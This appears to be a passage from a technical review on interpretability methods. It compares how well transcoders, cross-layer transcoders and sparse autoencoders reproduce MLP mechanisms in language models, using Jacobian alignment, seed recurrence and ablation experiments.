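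The three coordinates also varied separately in the rest of the data, so varied training text doesn't prevent the problem. By memorising the repeated input, the transcoder can handle it with one latent instead of three. Olah found that the effect grew with more repetition and a stronger sparsity penalty. Web text contains many repeated passages, such as licences and legal notices, so the sparsity penalty similarly favours memorisation in transcoders for language models.

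### A layer whose parts are known

For most MLPs, nobody knows what the right latents are. The sparse language model built by Korznikov and colleagues is an exception, because each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors. For each neuron, they found the highest cosine similarity between any latent's decoder direction and the vector the neuron adds to the MLP output, then averaged these values over all neurons.

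The transcoder's average was 52.6% higher than the SAE's, and its normalized error was 3.8 times lower. For scale, a dictionary of random directions would have an average of about 0.24.

Further runs, averaged over three seeds, show how error and recovery of the true vectors relate:

| Network | Normalized error | Cosine with written vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, k = 16 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| Transcoder, k = 8 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
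| Transcoder, k = 4 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| SAE, k = 16 | 0.025 | 0.469 |
| SAE, k = 8 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| SAE, k = 4 | 0.068 | 0.378 |

The transcoder with k = 4 and the SAE with k = 16 have almost the same error, but the transcoder's directions are much closer to the true ones. Lower error therefore doesn't fully explain why its directions are better, and measuring error isn't enough to tell how well a network has found the layer's parts.

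Even the most accurate transcoder, with an error below 1%, has an average cosine of only 0.720 with the vectors the neurons write. Its encoder directions match the neurons' input directions less well, with an average cosine of 0.593. One reason the cosines are low despite the small error is that squared error weights each neuron by how often and how strongly it fires, so a transcoder can miss rare neurons with almost no increase in FVU. The average cosine weights every neuron equally, including the 3.5% that almost never fire. Both cosines may still overstate the match, because one latent can match the input direction of one neuron and the written vector of another.

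Korznikov and colleagues argue that the sparse design suits SAEs too, since every output is a sparse sum of vectors that an SAE's decoder could represent exactly. That is fair for the decoder, but only the transcoder's encoder can copy the weighted sums that the layer uses. The transcoder's better match with the true vectors is therefore as weak a guide to results on dense, gated MLPs as its lower error is.

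Other experiments show that networks with similar outputs can have very different neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. Its normalized error was 0.078, but a typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained gated MLPs of several widths to imitate one layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP of the same width as the original explained 97.7% of the variance and matched 72.6% of the original neurons. One with an eighth as many neurons still explained 84.8% of the variance but matched only 0.9% of the original neurons, though it could have matched 12.5% by copying neurons one for one.

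### Comparing derivatives

Researchers can compare mechanisms without a known answer by checking whether the MLP and the transcoder respond alike to small changes in x. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between their Jacobians at the same token, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

alignment = Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / (‖A‖·‖B‖)

Here A is the MLP's Jacobian and B is the transcoder's, and researchers average the alignment over tokens. An alignment of 1 means the MLP and transcoder respond identically to every small input change, up to a constant factor. In the two-input example at (1, 1), the MLP's Jacobian is the identity matrix, while all four entries of the transcoder's are 1. The alignment is 2 / (√2 × 2) ≈ 0.71, even though the outputs are equal.

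Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured how well transcoders align with the MLP in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. At equal L0, larger transcoders seemed to align less well, even though a larger dictionary normally lowers reconstruction error. They also describe transcoder latents that work as a lookup table for addition, such as one for 6 plus 9 giving a last digit of 5. These latents give correct answers but miss the structure of a model that adds by transforming a geometric representation of numbers.

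Shabalin and Piotrowski measured which latents the alignment comes from. They call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine above a threshold, usually 0.7, with the input and output vectors of the same MLP neuron. A neuron in a gated MLP has two input vectors. When its activation is large, it responds mainly to their sum or their difference, depending on the activation's sign, so they count each neuron as two possible matches.

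Neuron-copying latents are a minority of the dictionary but fire often. With a threshold of 0.6, they make up 5.9% of the latents and 57.9% of the activations in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder about two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 1B. In Gemma 3 27B, the figures are 37.1% and 82.8%.

A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum over its active latents, so the alignment of any subset is easy to compute. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B:

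| Latents included | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|
| All | About 0.3 |
| Only those that copy neurons | About 0.3 |
| Only the others | About 0.05 |

Across six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, the other latents reached only about 0.1, except in the last few layers. In late layers, the MLP's own most active neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders. Part of that lead is built into the comparison, because each neuron that is kept contributes its exact share of the MLP's Jacobian.

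The low score doesn't by itself show that the other latents are wrong. If they perfectly reproduced a part of the MLP's Jacobian that held only 0.25% of the matrix's squared size, their alignment would still be only √0.0025 = 0.05. The measured value could therefore mean that the latents describe a small part of the Jacobian accurately, or that they describe a large part poorly.

A perfect transcoder might not reach an alignment of 1 either. In Olah's example, a feature is spread over ten neurons that also help represent other features. When that feature is active, the MLP's Jacobian should have one large singular value for it and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A good transcoder can leave out those other roles. Alignment also weights every direction of x equally, including directions along which x barely varies in real text, and it covers only very small changes. Shabalin and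 Piotrowski did not test larger interventions on the whole transcoder.

Olah suggests adding the mismatch between the Jacobians, A and B, to the training loss. Computing the full matrices takes a lot of compute, so training can instead penalise ‖Av − Bv‖² for a random vector v. In Olah's toy model, this removed the memorising latent but left some of the others slightly rotated. A transcoder could lower the penalty without becoming more faithful by learning latents with large weights and strongly negative biases, because such latents have large derivatives but are barely active. Alignment would also no longer be an independent test of a transcoder trained this way.

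### Which latents come back after retraining?

If a latent reflects something in the MLP, it should also appear in another training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with k = 64 on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders in each pair differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring if the other transcoder had a latent whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original's.

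| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring latents | Share of the dictionary | Share of recurring latents that copy a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% |

Expanding the dictionary from 262,144 latents to a million added only about 1,600 recurring ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that larger dictionaries are unlikely to find many more consistent latents, and that the latents unrelated to single neurons are partly arbitrary.

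Their own JumpReLU transcoders are an exception. With 262,144 latents, 67,000 recurred but only 13,000 copied a neuron, so most of the recurring latents did not copy neurons. The instability of the TopK transcoders may therefore come from how they were trained. The TopK latents that did not copy neurons ended training with a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, and latents that stay close to different starting points will differ between runs. In the JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, most active latents had moved far from where they started.

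Recurrence is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Olah's memorising latent arises from a repeated input, so retraining on the same data would probably produce it again. Conversely, two runs might divide the range of a continuous feature, such as a token's position in a line, at different points without either being wrong.

Removing latents gives more direct evidence about their role. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, and setting them to zero cuts accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents in a public transcoder that write to the same output subspace as these neurons. When they subtracted the contributions of all 87 from the real MLP's output, accuracy fell to 30.6%. When they removed only the 63 latents whose decoders closely matched the neurons, accuracy fell to 75.2%.

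The other 24 latents had no noticeable effect on their own, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 caused a drop 44.6 percentage points larger than removing only the 63. The 24 therefore seem to carry information that matters once the main latents are gone, so calling them artifacts may be too strong.

### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

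A per-layer transcoder has to match the output of every MLP after a single nonlinear step. Olah notes that this limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the MLP's. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom because a latent at an early layer can write a later layer's output directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that common sparsity penalties reward these transcoders for leaving out intermediate steps.

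The paper's toy model has two MLP layers and four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1. It determines whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer each detect one way a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 when a = 1 and b = −1, and 0 for the other three combinations. The second layer adds the four results and outputs ReLU(sum − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

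A cross-layer transcoder reproduced all the outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders were equally accurate but kept both steps of the computation.

A simplified version of the shortcut shows where the two mechanisms differ. The latent ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) fires only on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), and three similar latents cover the other cases in which both pairs differ. Together, the four latents give the right final answer on all 16 possible inputs. But if a researcher deletes the first layer's signal that a differs from b before the second layer reads it, the original model's final output on (1, −1, 1, −1) falls from 1 to 0, while the shortcut's stays at 1. The outputs also differ on inputs outside the training data, such as a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, where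 the original model outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0.

The incentive arises because sparsity methods favour one latent that writes to several layers over several latents that each write to one. With TopK, an active latent uses one of the k places however many layers it writes to. Other cross-layer transcoders pay a penalty proportional to the length of the vector formed by joining all the latent's decoder directions. If a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, that length is √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate latents would add up to 4. The shortcut can also raise the replacement score, which favours shorter paths.

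The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active latents at the first layer as at later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In circuit graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top prediction came from the first two layers when the graph used a cross-layer transcoder, but it built up steadily across layers when the graph used per-layer transcoders. For a passage from a software licence, the cross-layer graph suggested that the model relied only on memorisation, while the per-layer graph also included general latents for lists of verbs.

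The Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so their training may explain part of the difference. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence text either, so the cross-layer account could be correct. Shabalin and Piotrowski add some indirect support. In two public cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled single neurons less, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 across layers. But a real feature that several layers build together would also write to later layers without resembling one neuron.

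The shortcut in the toy example is a legitimate way to compute the same function in a single layer, but a circuit diagram should show which solution the model uses. The simplified shortcut above also leads to wrong predictions about both new inputs and interventions, so it matters even on the more pragmatic view that a wrong mechanism is a problem only if it causes such errors.

Penalising the length of each layer's decoder vector separately would stop the penalty from favouring latents that write to many layers. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this barely changed how active latents were spread across layers.

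### Why SAEs are less exposed to this error

An MLP-output SAE describes what the output contains, not how the MLP produced it. Olah describes the difference between SAEs and transcoders as modelling a representation versus modelling a computation. In the two-input example, an SAE could use one latent for the output (1, 1), correctly reflecting that the two outputs always occur together in the text. If a researcher then removes x₁, the original MLP still runs and outputs (0, 1). The SAE may reconstruct this output badly, but the mistake shows up as reconstruction error.

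With a transcoder, the same mistake can go unnoticed. The local replacement models of Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's error on the original prompt as a constant. In this example that error is zero, so the replacement model would still output (0, 0) after the intervention. Only running the real MLP on the changed input would reveal the mistake.

However, SAE latents aren't necessarily the model's own units. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE recovered the true vectors less well than the transcoder did. When Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated their seed test on MLP-output SAEs with 262,144 latents and k = 64, only 4.8% of the latents recurred, compared with about 8% for the matching transcoders. This instability is less of a problem if the SAE is only used to describe the MLP's outputs, since two different dictionaries can both do that accurately. But such a description doesn't explain the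 MLP's step in a circuit.
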